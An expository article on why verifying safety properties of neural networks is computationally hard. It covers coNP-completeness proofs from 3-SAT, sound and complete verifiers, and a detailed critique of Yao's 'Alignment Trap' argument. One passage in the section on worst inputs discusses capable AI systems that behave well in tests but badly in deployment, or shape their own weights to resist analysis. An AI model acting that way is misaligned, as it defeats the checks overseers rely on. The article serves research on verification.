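# The computational difficulty of verifying safety properties of learned systems

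## What verifying a learned system means

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a training procedure adjusted to fit data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Neural networks are the main example. Verifying such a system means establishing that a precise statement about it, called its specification, holds for every input the statement covers, or at least holds with a stated probability. Engineers have verified circuits and ordinary programs in this sense for decades, but learned systems are much harder to verify. A single test takes one run of the system, while a proof that covers every input can, with current methods, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

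Write $f$ for the system, $X$ for the set of covered inputs and $S$ for the safe set, meaning the outputs that the specification allows. The claim to verify is

$$f(x) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) states the same claim as an implication, that if the input lies in one set, the output lies in another. When the right output depends on the input, as with a brake that should engage only when something is in the way, $S$ becomes a set of input-output pairs. A behaviour is one input and the system's output for it, and a counterexample is a covered input on which the system leaves the safe set.

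Researchers most often test their tools on a specification called local robustness. Given an input $c$, such as a photograph, and a small distance $\epsilon$, it requires the classifier to give every input within $\epsilon$ of $c$ the same label it gives $c$. In the usual version, each pixel's value may change by at most $\epsilon$, so $X$ is a small box around the photograph.

### One behaviour and all behaviours

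Suppose a controller reads five sensors, each reporting a 16-bit number, and opens a valve by some amount. Under its specification, the valve must never open beyond nine tenths, whatever the sensor readings. Checking one behaviour is easy, since it only requires running the controller once on five readings and comparing the output with the limit. Checking every behaviour this way means running the controller on every combination of readings. One sensor has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible readings, so five have $2^{80}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, combinations. At a billion checks a second, this would take about 38 million years. A million machines running in parallel would finish in 38 years, but adding a sixth sensor would increase that to two and a half million years. Even a small colour image, 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels for each of three colours, has $2^{24576}$ possible values,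 far more than the sensors have.

The difficulty of verification depends on the form of $f$ as well as the size of $X$. Suppose the controller multiplied each reading by a fixed weight and added up the results. Its output would be largest when every sensor with a positive weight had its highest reading and every sensor with a negative weight had its lowest. Five simple choices, one per sensor, would therefore give the largest output over all $2^{80}$ possible inputs.

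Neural networks depart from straight lines, and a very common way of doing so is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. *Fast and Complete* (2020), a paper on verification algorithms, defines a network of such units layer by layer. Start with $g^{(0)}(x) = x$. Layer $i$ forms weighted sums of what the previous layer produced and then replaces every negative result with zero:

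$$h^{(i)}(x) = W^{(i)} g^{(i-1)}(x), \qquad g^{(i)}(x) = \max\bigl(0,\, h^{(i)}(x)\bigr).$$

Here $W^{(i)}$ is a table of learned weights. The last layer, number $L$, skips the replacement, so $f(x) = h^{(L)}(x)$. (Networks in use also add a learned constant to each sum.)

For any given input, each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its sum unchanged. If the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and a computer can find its worst case quickly. Two units are enough to make a bend, since $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$ equals $|x|$, which is one straight line to the left of zero and another to the right. With $n$ units there are up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off, so eighty units allow as many combinations as the five sensors have readings. Most of these combinations may never occur on a covered input, but somebody has to show that. *Floating-Point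 Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* links the worst-case amount of computation to the number of non-linear units, and notes that networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice.

### Short refutations, long proofs

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple example of a failed specification. The system is $f(x) = x$, and the claim is that the output is at least 1 whenever $x$ is within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 refutes the claim, and one run of the system confirms this regardless of how the input was found.

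The same holds for ReLU networks in general, even when inputs are real numbers, which can have endless decimals. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) relies on the classical fact that if a network with rational weights has any counterexample, it has one that can be written with fractions of modest length. This is because, within each on-off combination, the inputs that fail are the solutions to a system of linear inequalities, and a solvable system of that kind always has a solution that is short to write down.

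Safety has no comparable witness, because even a billion examples of good behaviour leave the system's other behaviours unchecked. Describing the extent of this asymmetry requires some terms from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input.

- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.
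- **NP** contains those in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use Sudoku to illustrate: filling the grid can be painstaking, checking a filled grid takes seconds.
- **coNP** is the mirror image, in which every "no" has a short, quickly checked proof. "Is this ReLU network safe?" belongs here, because a counterexample proves the "no".
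- **#P** (read "sharp P") contains counting problems: how many solutions exist, or, for a finite set of inputs, how many of them fail.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Many questions about whether a player can force a win in a game of limited length fall here.
- **Undecidable** problems have no algorithm that answers every instance correctly, with any amount of time or memory. Whether an arbitrary program ever halts is the standard case.

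Bournez and colleagues prove that deciding whether some input drives a ReLU network into a forbidden region is NP-complete, even when no layer has more than four units. Deciding whether every input stays out is therefore coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, not all safe networks have short proofs of safety, because every problem in coNP can be translated into a question about whether some network is safe, and short proofs for all safe networks would give short proofs throughout coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, though nobody has proved it. Proving that P differs from NP would not rule out short safety proofs, since NP and coNP could still be equal.

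These statements concern the hardest networks of each size. A particular network may have a one-line safety proof, for instance if its weights are so small that no input could push the output near the limit. If the usual conjectures hold, no method is fast on all networks.

Basu and Sabin report that P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026 and that most computer scientists expected the classes to differ. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised his confidence that they differ by one point, to 96 percent, after Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue. In October, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for $n$ variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them.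 Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve it grows like $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero. The paper's algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$, and it also counts the solutions.

This matters here because the classic hardness proof for ReLU networks starts from 3-SAT. The proof still rules out a polynomial-time method unless P equals NP, but the claim that exponential time is unavoidable can no longer rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The discovery doesn't provide a usable verifier either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through the parameters of a similar algorithm that OpenAI announced the same month. It amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory.

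### Why the methods for written code do not carry over

Ordinary programs also have astronomically many inputs, but engineers still prove things about them by dividing the proof to match the program's structure. Consider a routine that sorts a list by repeatedly picking the smallest remaining item and putting it next in line. The programmer's intermediate goal was that after $k$ rounds, the first $k$ places would hold the $k$ smallest items in order. A verifier needs to check only that each round preserves this property, and a short argument then shows that the routine correctly sorts lists of every length. In a larger program, each function and loop has some such purpose, which a verifier can use to prove one part of the whole.

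Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce the error on the data, and nobody assigns any particular unit a job. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that neurons and layers lack the clear meanings that variables and statements have in a program. They argue that this also affects testing. Software testers measure what share of a program's statements their tests exercise. Researchers have copied this idea by counting exercised neurons, but the resulting score may have no relation to the property being tested.

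Often the specification is missing as well. Engineers turn to machine learning partly because they cannot write down the function they want, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, and for the same reason they have trouble defining $S$ for a verifier. The valve controller is easier to specify because its limit is a number, but nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Local robustness is popular in part because it requires only that the answer stay the same, without defining the right answer. A network that mistakes the pedestrian in photograph $c$ for a lamp post can therefore be perfectly robust at $c$, and robustness at $c$ implies nothing about a photograph taken from across the street.

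Even engineers who know what they want to verify need a language with a fixed meaning to write it in. The standard language is VNN-LIB, which replaced the separate formats that each tool used before 2020. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) finds that the first version lacked a precise syntax and semantics, and that it relied on an outside format for the networks themselves, whose meaning was informal and kept changing. Two tools could therefore, in principle, interpret the same file as different verification problems. Version 2.0 supplies the missing definitions.

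### Three claims about failure

People who call a system safe may have any of three claims in mind:

1. No covered input fails.
2. The violation rate is below a stated bound.
3. No failure has been seen.

The first is the claim $f(x) \in S$ for every $x$ in $X$. The second needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution $p$ over inputs. For a finite $X$ the violation rate is the total probability of the inputs that fail:

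$$\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \notin S]\; p(x),$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Bensalem and colleagues define the error of a classifier in the same way, with $p$ describing how often each input turns up in use, and match it to a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, the probability that a system fails on a random demand. The third claim is a record of past tests.

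Suppose that exactly one of the $2^{80}$ combinations of sensor readings opens the valve too far. Then the first claim is false. If all combinations are equally likely, the second is true even for a bound of $10^{-24}$. The third will almost certainly be true as well, because a year of random tests at a billion a second would have a chance of about one in 38 million of hitting the bad combination. These probabilities assume uniform sampling, but the actual risk depends on where the readings come from. A broken sensor, or a person who wants the valve open, can produce the bad combination even though it is very unlikely under uniform sampling.

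A clean test record supports a bound on the violation rate only if the testers drew their inputs from the stated distribution, and the bound holds only with some stated confidence. Computing the rate exactly is a counting task. When every covered input has nonzero probability, this task is at least as hard as checking the first claim, because knowing whether the rate is zero settles that claim.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that statistical guarantees are the realistic aim for learned components. They argue that a perfect model for a real-world task is unlikely because modern networks are large and testers easily find failures in them. This argument is persuasive for a network that interprets street scenes, but less so for a small controller with five inputs and a numerical limit, where a full proof may be possible.

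### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes $f$, $X$ and $S$ and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated". (The word has a different meaning in "NP-complete".) The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also requires a complete verifier to report only real counterexamples, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) makes this a requirement for soundness. The difference matters little, because running the system once on a reported counterexample shows whether it is real.

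Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "holds" is complete, even by the survey's definition. Trying all $2^{80}$ sensor readings is both sound and complete but would take 38 million years.

A verifier that is both sound and complete can be slow. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier in practice has to use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds the output in each, and takes exponential time in the worst case. An incomplete verifier replaces the network with a simplified version that a computer can analyse in polynomial time. To remain sound, the simplified version must allow every output that the real network can produce, and it usually allows others too. For example,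 interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the method puts $x - x$ between $-1$ and 1, because it does not record that both terms are the same number. A verifier built on it therefore cannot prove that $x - x$ stays below one half and has to return "unknown", although the true value is always zero. An "unknown" result is thus not evidence of danger, because some systems are safe even though the tool cannot prove it.

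Some statistical methods relax soundness instead, and accept a small, stated probability of wrongly reporting that a property holds. Soundness can also fail by accident, through a programming error or a proof that assumes exact real arithmetic and ignores the rounding that occurs when the network runs. Such failures are hard to notice. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems for verifiers, starts from the case in which one tool reports that a property holds, the others cannot prove it, and none can find a counterexample. It is then hard to tell whether the first tool is better than the others or wrong.

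## Whether a small safe set makes verification hard

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that past some level of AI capability, nobody can achieve or verify the safety that society demands. The argument builds on the intuition that a smaller safe set makes verification harder, because a verifier has to show that every output falls inside it. According to the paper, as AI systems grow more capable, a failure can do more harm, so society tolerates fewer of them, just as industrial risk analysts accept a lower frequency for accidents that kill more people. The tolerated violation rate therefore falls toward zero. Meanwhile, safe systems are a vanishing fraction of all possible systems, and checking whether a given system is safe is coNP-complete.

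Verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, but this difficulty comes from how a system computes its outputs and has little to do with how few systems are safe.

### Counting safe functions

Suppose a system reads $m$ bits and answers with a single bit. It has $2^m$ possible inputs, and a function assigns one of two answers to each of them, which makes $2^{2^m}$ possible functions. If only one of these is safe, such as the function that always answers 0, the safe fraction is

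$$2^{-2^m}.$$

For four bits that is 1 in 65,536, and for ten bits it is about 1 in $10^{308}$. Yao defines $m$ as the number of inputs, but the formula works only if $m$ is the number of bits. With $m$ inputs there would be $2^m$ functions, and running any one of them once on each input would check it completely in $m$ runs.

Real specifications usually allow more than one function. If a brake must engage on $k$ of the inputs and either answer is acceptable on the others, the fraction of functions that are safe is $2^{-k}$. A lenient specification can still give a tiny fraction. If a valve has ten settings and nine of them are safe whatever the input, a random function of ten input bits chooses a safe setting on all 1,024 inputs with a probability of about $10^{-47}$. The fraction is tiny because there are many inputs, regardless of whether the valve's controller is easy to verify.

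When only one function is safe and the system can be any logic circuit, verifying the system means deciding whether its circuit always agrees with a given one. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, recalls the well-known result that this problem is coNP-complete. Verification is much easier if the safe function always answers 0 and the system is a single unit that adds up weighted bits and answers 1 when the sum exceeds a threshold of zero or more. The unit is safe exactly when its positive weights add up to no more than the threshold, which takes one addition to check. The safe function and its share of all functions can be the same in both cases, so the small size of the safe set doesn't explain the difference in difficulty.

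Verification can also be hard when nearly every function is safe. Suppose a circuit reads $m$ bits and outputs $2m$ bits, and only the all-zeros output is unsafe. A random function produces that output on a given input with probability $2^{-2m}$, so at most a fraction $2^{-m}$ of functions produce it on any of their $2^m$ inputs. For 20 input bits, that is fewer than one function in a million. But a circuit can evaluate a logical formula on its input and output all zeros exactly when the formula is true. Such a circuit is safe if and only if no input makes the formula true, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

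A count of functions is also a poor guide to the systems that people or training procedures produce, because many different circuits compute the same function. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, met this problem when it wanted a property that a random circuit could have only by an outrageous coincidence. Its first candidate, described in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, was that a circuit with $n$ input bits outputs 1 on every input. Only one of the $2^{2^n}$ possible functions does this, but some of the most natural ways of generating random circuits produce mostly constant functions, so the property is not surprising.

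### The volume of safe weights

Yao also measures rarity in terms of a network's weights, and states a theorem that the weight settings for which a ReLU network is robustly safe have Lebesgue measure zero. A robustly safe network stays safe under small changes to any input. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A line in a plane, for example, has measure zero, and a dart thrown at random hits it with probability zero.

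The theorem fails for networks that are safe by a margin. Suppose the five-sensor valve controller scales each reading to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds up the results. The valve then never opens beyond 0.5, and its limit is 0.9. If every weight changes by up to 0.07, the valve still never opens beyond 0.85. Every choice of five weights between 0.03 and 0.17 is therefore safe, and these choices fill a five-dimensional box with a small but nonzero volume of $0.14^5$, or about 0.00005.

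The same reasoning applies to deep ReLU networks. Their outputs vary continuously with the inputs and weights, so if a network is safe with a margin on a closed and bounded set of inputs, any small enough change to its weights moves every output by less than that margin. The network therefore lies at the center of a ball of safe weight settings.

Yao assumes that the safe settings have positive volume and tries to derive a contradiction. It follows from the assumption that around some safe setting, the share of safe settings approaches 100 percent as the neighbourhood shrinks. Yao then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the margin until the network is no longer robustly safe, and treats this as the contradiction. But nearly all of a setting's neighbours can be safe even if one is unsafe. And if the network starts with more margin than it needs, the weights must move some minimum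 distance before it becomes unsafe, so every setting close enough to the starting point is safe. Yao also states in the proof that the margin varies continuously with the weights, which is enough to give the safe settings positive volume whenever some network exceeds the required margin.

The set of safe systems does have measure zero under some specifications that leave no slack. If the valve must open to exactly 0.5 for all readings, a controller that adds weighted readings to a constant must have all five weights at zero and a constant of 0.5, which is a single point in weight space. Yao extends the claim from perfect safety to every positive tolerance, but the argument reverses the subset relation by treating the systems that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a strict one. The extended claim would also apply to a tolerance of 100 percent, which every system meets.

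A simulation in the paper has a similar problem. Yao drew 50,000 linear policies at random, found that 186 of them (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability of at most 0.01, and presented this as support for the measure-zero result. If the set of such policies had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) searches for a region of safe weights, a large box around a trained network's weights in which every network meets a specification. The method uses interval arithmetic on ranges of weights, which takes at most four times as much computation as running the network. The specification is a minimum average accuracy on earlier data, so networks in the box can still make individual errors.

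Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the method to agents in small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice. In every state where some action could lead straight into a hole, their stricter specification requires the agent to choose one that cannot. While the agent learns a new task, they clip each weight back into the box after every update, so the guarantee holds throughout.

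### Training is not a random draw

Even if safe weights were very rare, a training procedure might still find them. Yao proves that training paths almost never reach the safe weights, but the proof assumes that the safe weights form an extremely thin set and that almost every path starting outside this set stays outside. The second assumption is nearly the conclusion. Yao justifies it by noting that a generic curve misses a thin enough set, but training moves the weights in a direction that reduces a loss. For example, gradient descent on the sum of the squares of three weights approaches the point where all three are zero from any starting position, although a generic curve in three dimensions would miss that point.

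In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would already predict text almost exactly as Pythia 31M, a small language model, does after training. The probability was about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, yet ordinary training produced Pythia. For comparison, a single safe function on 30 bits is about one in $10^{320{,}000{,}000}$ of all such functions.

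Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimate is to the true value. Many other networks would have served as well as this one, so training didn't have to produce this one in particular. Still, the example makes it hard to argue from a tiny fraction alone that training cannot succeed. Whether training produces a safe system depends on whether the data and the training objective reward safety, which the volume of the safe region doesn't determine.

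### Tolerances above zero

Yao's hardness theorem holds for perfect safety and for tolerances below $2^{-m}$. The proof turns a logical formula with $m$ variables into a system that fails wherever the formula is false. If all $2^m$ inputs are equally likely, a single failing input gives a violation rate of $2^{-m}$, so a system meets a tolerance below that exactly when no covered input fails.

The theorem covers a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ only up to $m = 29$ input bits, because $10^{-9}$ is above $2^{-m}$ for any larger $m$. Yao nevertheless applies the theorem to practical tolerances, and writes that $10^{-9}$ falls "squarely within this intractable region" once a system is complex enough. A system with 29 input bits has about 537 million inputs, which a computer doing a billion checks a second can get through in about half a second. For the 80 bits of the five sensors, the theorem covers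 only tolerances below about $8 \times 10^{-25}$. Adding input bits that the formula ignores extends the hardness to somewhat larger tolerances, such as those just below $2^{-\sqrt{m}}$. But these also shrink toward zero as $m$ grows, so any fixed tolerance is eventually too large for the result to cover.

Society's falling tolerance for failure would not close this gap either, because the tolerated rate would have to halve with every added input bit. An input of 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text. If a system with inputs of that length and a violation rate of $2^{-100}$ had run a billion times a second since the Big Bang, it would have failed 0.0003 times on average. It is hard to imagine a regulator requiring a lower rate, as long as the inputs come from the stated distribution.

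Exact answers at a fixed tolerance can still be hard to compute. A verifier would have to count the failing inputs almost exactly to tell a failure rate just below $10^{-9}$ from one just above it. Engineers can usually tolerate some error near the threshold. Random sampling can distinguish a rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-9}$ with high confidence, and the number of runs needed doesn't grow with $m$.

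### When the size of the safe set matters

The size of $S$, the set of allowed outputs, is no better a guide to difficulty. Suppose the controller adds 0.5 to a weighted sum of its five scaled readings, with every weight equal to 0.0000002, and the specification allows only openings between 0.5 and 0.500001. The safe interval covers a millionth of the valve's range, but two runs are enough to prove that the controller meets the specification, one with every reading at its lowest and one with every reading at its highest.

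A limit such as "at most 0.9" allows every number on a half-line, yet checking a deep ReLU network against it can be coNP-hard. Yao's own hardness proof uses a system with two possible outputs, one safe and one unsafe, so half of them are safe. An empty safe set, the smallest possible, makes verification trivial because every system fails.

Small safe sets cause trouble when a behaviour consists of many steps. If each of 1,000 steps is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, only about 0.004 percent of sequences are safe throughout. To make 99 percent of sequences safe, the probability of failure at each step must be about one in 100,000. In practice, steps are often not independent, and if all the failures occur in the same 1 percent of sequences, the other 99 percent are safe. But someone who doesn't know how the failures are related has to add up the risks of the steps.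 Anisimov and colleagues point out that the bound in an earlier method for safe policy updates grows with episode length until it guarantees nothing.

A proof that covers every state avoids this accumulation. On the frozen lake, every action the certified agent takes leads to a safe state, where the same guarantee applies again, so the guarantee holds for episodes of any length.

An incomplete verifier also needs tighter bounds when the safe set is thin. The interval bounds on $x - x$, for example, are too loose to prove a limit of one half but tight enough to prove a limit of 2. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that interval bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and according to Anisimov and colleagues, tighter methods need more computation. Shrinking the safe set can therefore increase the computation a proof needs. But the difficulty depends on the distance between the network's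 worst output and the edge of the safe set, so a network that stays far inside a small safe set may be easier to verify than one that comes close to the edge of a large one.

Irregular safe sets are hard to write down. Two numbers describe an interval of any width, but an arbitrary subset of a million outputs generally takes about a million bits to describe, since there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ such subsets and each needs its own description. Yao raises the related worry that when a specification has to satisfy many people, each of whom forbids some outputs, there may be no permitted outputs left even if each person's demands are reasonable.

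A small safe set is an obstacle to agreeing on a specification, but it need not make verification harder. If ten people each set an upper limit on how far a valve may open, the joint specification is the lowest of the ten limits. If each instead submits an irregular list of forbidden openings, the joint specification may be as long as all the lists combined.

### Rare safety and rare failure

Having few safe systems affects testing very differently from having few failing inputs. When safe functions are rare, a typical function may fail on a large share of its inputs. For example, a random one-bit function that should always answer 0 is wrong on about half of its inputs, so it has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. ARC gave up its first candidate property partly because a few random runs expose nearly all the random circuits that lack it. Testing is ineffective when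 a system fails on very few inputs, like the valve controller with one bad combination among $2^{80}$.

Safe circuits and failing inputs can both be rare. ARC settled on a property of reversible circuits, which turn $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits without ever sending two inputs to the same output. The property covers inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and a circuit fails if its output for any of them also ends in $n$ zeros. If a random reversible circuit behaves like a random permutation, as theorists conjecture, it is safe with probability only about $e^{-2^n}$, yet only about one covered input in $2^n$ makes it fail. For $n = 40$, such a circuit is almost certainly unsafe, but a tester would need about a trillion runs to find a failure. In 2025 ARC took on the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output (*Competing with sampling*).

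One of Yao's constructions confuses rare safety with rare failure. It uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and the system behaves catastrophically whenever the first bit of the function's output is 1. This happens on about half of all inputs, so a tester needs about two random runs to find a failure. Yao argues that finding one takes exponential effort because it would mean breaking the cryptography, but that would be true only if the trigger were rare, for example if the system failed on a single secret password.

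Another of Yao's arguments relies on rare failure. For any finite list of test inputs that omits at least one possible input, there is a system that is safe on every listed input but catastrophic on an unlisted one. This is true regardless of how many systems are safe.

### Worst inputs and worst networks

Complexity results describe the hardest cases, and Yao anticipates the objection that typical cases may be easy. The sorting algorithm Quicksort, for instance, is slow on its worst inputs but fast in practice. Yao replies that highly capable AI systems are optimisers that seek out edge cases. They may also behave well in tests but badly in deployment, or create situations unlike any in their training, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

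These are good reasons to worry about the worst input, and to want a claim that covers every input rather than a bound on the violation rate. But coNP-completeness is a worst-case result over networks, so the weights of a particular network may still be easy to analyse, even if that network searches for dangerous inputs. A sorting program has to accept any list it receives, whereas developers can choose their networks. They can train a network to be easier to verify and refuse to deploy it if the verifier returns "unknown".

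Yao's defence would be stronger if the most capable networks were also the hardest to verify, or if a deceptive system could shape its own weights to resist analysis. Both are possible, but the theorems don't establish either. Settling the matter would take evidence about the networks that training actually produces.

ARC conjectures that rarity can help a verifier. If a circuit has a property that is very unlikely to arise by chance, some structure inside the circuit should explain it. In the formal version, a single fast verifier accepts a short explanation for every safe reversible circuit, but accepts no explanation for 99 percent of random circuits. The verifier may accept explanations for some unsafe circuits, so an explanation is weaker than a proof. If the figure were 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Nobody has proved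 the 99 percent version either, and ARC expects that it may be impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if someone finds a verifier that works.

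## Hardness theorems for networks of fixed size

The weights of a ReLU network can encode a logic problem in such a way that verifying the network requires solving the problem. Proofs that verification is hard all use some version of this idea. The simplest version encodes a 3-SAT problem and needs only one hidden layer of ReLU units between the inputs and the output.

### From a formula to a network

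A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause contains three literals and is true if at least one of them is true, and a literal is a variable or its negation. An example from *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) has four variables and three clauses:

$$(X_0 \lor X_1 \lor X_2) \land (\lnot X_0 \lor X_1 \lor \lnot X_2) \land (\lnot X_1 \lor X_2 \lor X_3)$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". The formula is satisfiable, because all three clauses are true whenever $X_1$ and $X_2$ are.

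The matching network has one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The literal $X_i$ has the value $x_i$, and $\lnot X_i$ has the value $1 - x_i$. If $s_j$ is the sum of the three literals in clause $j$, the network computes the clause as

$$c_j(x) = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - s_j(x)\bigr),$$

which equals $s_j$ up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. When all inputs are zeros and ones, a true clause scores 1 and a false clause scores 0, so the scores add up to the number of true clauses.

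Fractional inputs would spoil this count. If every input is one half, every literal is one half, every clause sum is 1.5 and every clause scores 1, even if the formula has no solution. The network therefore subtracts a penalty for each input,

$$p(x_i) = x_i - \max(0,\, 2x_i - 1),$$

which is the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. For $m$ clauses and $n$ variables, the output is

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j(x) \;-\; K \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i),$$

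where $K$ is at least the number of times any variable occurs. In the example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ occur three times each, so $K = 3$ is enough. The input with one half everywhere then scores $3 - 3 \times 2 = -3$.

The penalty is always large enough. If an entry of the input is 0.3, lowering it to 0 reduces the clauses' total by at most 0.3 for each occurrence of the variable, or at most $0.3K$ overall, while the penalty shrinks by exactly $0.3K$, so $F$ doesn't fall. An entry of 0.8 can be raised to 1 in the same way. Any input can therefore be rounded to zeros and ones without lowering $F$, so the maximum of $F$ over all inputs is the largest number of clauses that any assignment makes true.

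This number is $m$ if the formula is satisfiable and at most $m - 1$ if it is not. So the specification

$$F(x) \le m - \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } x \in [0,1]^n$$

holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The example formula produces an unsafe network, which reaches 3 although the limit is 2.5. For a safe one, take three variables and all eight clauses that contain each of them once, negated or not. Every assignment makes exactly one of the eight clauses false, so $F$ never exceeds 7, and the limit is 7.5.

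The network needs only $m + 2n$ units, so a computer can build it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and so every problem in NP, because all of them translate into 3-SAT. This makes it NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network has a counterexample, and coNP-hard to decide whether it is safe. Since unsafe ReLU networks always have short counterexamples, the two problems are NP-complete and coNP-complete, respectively.

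A wide safety margin doesn't help in the worst case. One more unit turns $F$ into

$$G(x) = \max\bigl(0,\, 2F(x) - 2m + 1\bigr),$$

whose output lies between 0 and 1. If the formula is satisfiable, $G$ reaches 1 somewhere. If not, $G$ is 0 on every input and stays far below a limit of one half. Even an estimate of the maximum that may be off by a factor of a thousand would distinguish the two cases, because a thousand times zero is still zero. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that approximating a network's maximum within any factor is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

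This limits incomplete verifiers, which compute upper bounds on the output in polynomial time. Unless P equals NP, every such method gives a bound of 1 or more for some network $G$ whose output is always 0. Otherwise the method would decide which formulas are satisfiable.

### The original proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues published the first proof of NP-completeness in 2017, in the paper that introduced their verifier Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof.

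To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they gave no argument that a short counterexample always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are on, which takes one bit per unit. Finding an input that fits the guess is then a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that can be solved in polynomial time. In the 2022 version of their paper, they also derive the missing bound on the length of a counterexample.

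To show hardness, Katz and colleagues attached a test to each input, with a small constant $\varepsilon$:

$$\max(0,\, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\, x + \varepsilon - 1).$$

They required the result to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$, and claimed that only inputs within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1 would pass. But every $x$ between 0 and 1 passes if $\varepsilon$ is at most one half. At $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$, for instance, the result is 0. Setting every input to one half would therefore give a counterexample for every formula, satisfiable or not.

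Sälzer and Lange replaced the test with $\max(0, \tfrac{1}{2} - x) + \max(0, x - \tfrac{1}{2}) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is zero only at 0 and 1 and equals $-p$ between them. Katz and colleagues fixed this gap differently in an extended version of their paper, but left the other open. The theorem is true, but for about four years people cited a proof of it that didn't work.

### Which restrictions help

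Most ordinary restrictions on networks don't exclude the ones made from formulas, even though these look artificial. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single output and one hidden layer of $m + 2n$ units, the same size as $F$. It also remains NP-hard when each unit has at most two nonzero incoming weights, or when the only weights allowed are zero, one negative number and one positive number.

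Limiting the number of ReLU units does make verification easier. With $u$ units, a verifier can solve one linear program for each of the $2^u$ combinations of on and off units. For 20 units that is about a million linear programs, and for any fixed $u$ the total time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

Having few inputs helps too, but less than one might hope. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches between off and on along a straight line. Fifty lines cut a plane into at most 1,276 pieces, although fifty units have about $10^{15}$ combinations of on and off. With $d$ inputs and $n$ units, the number of pieces grows like $n^d$. Within each piece the first layer is linear, so the units of the second layer again switch along straight boundaries and cut the piece into up to about $n^d$ smaller ones. If the network has $\ell$ layers including the output layer, it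 ends up with about

$$n^{(\ell - 1)d}$$

pieces. The whole network is linear on each piece, and a verifier can check each with a linear program.

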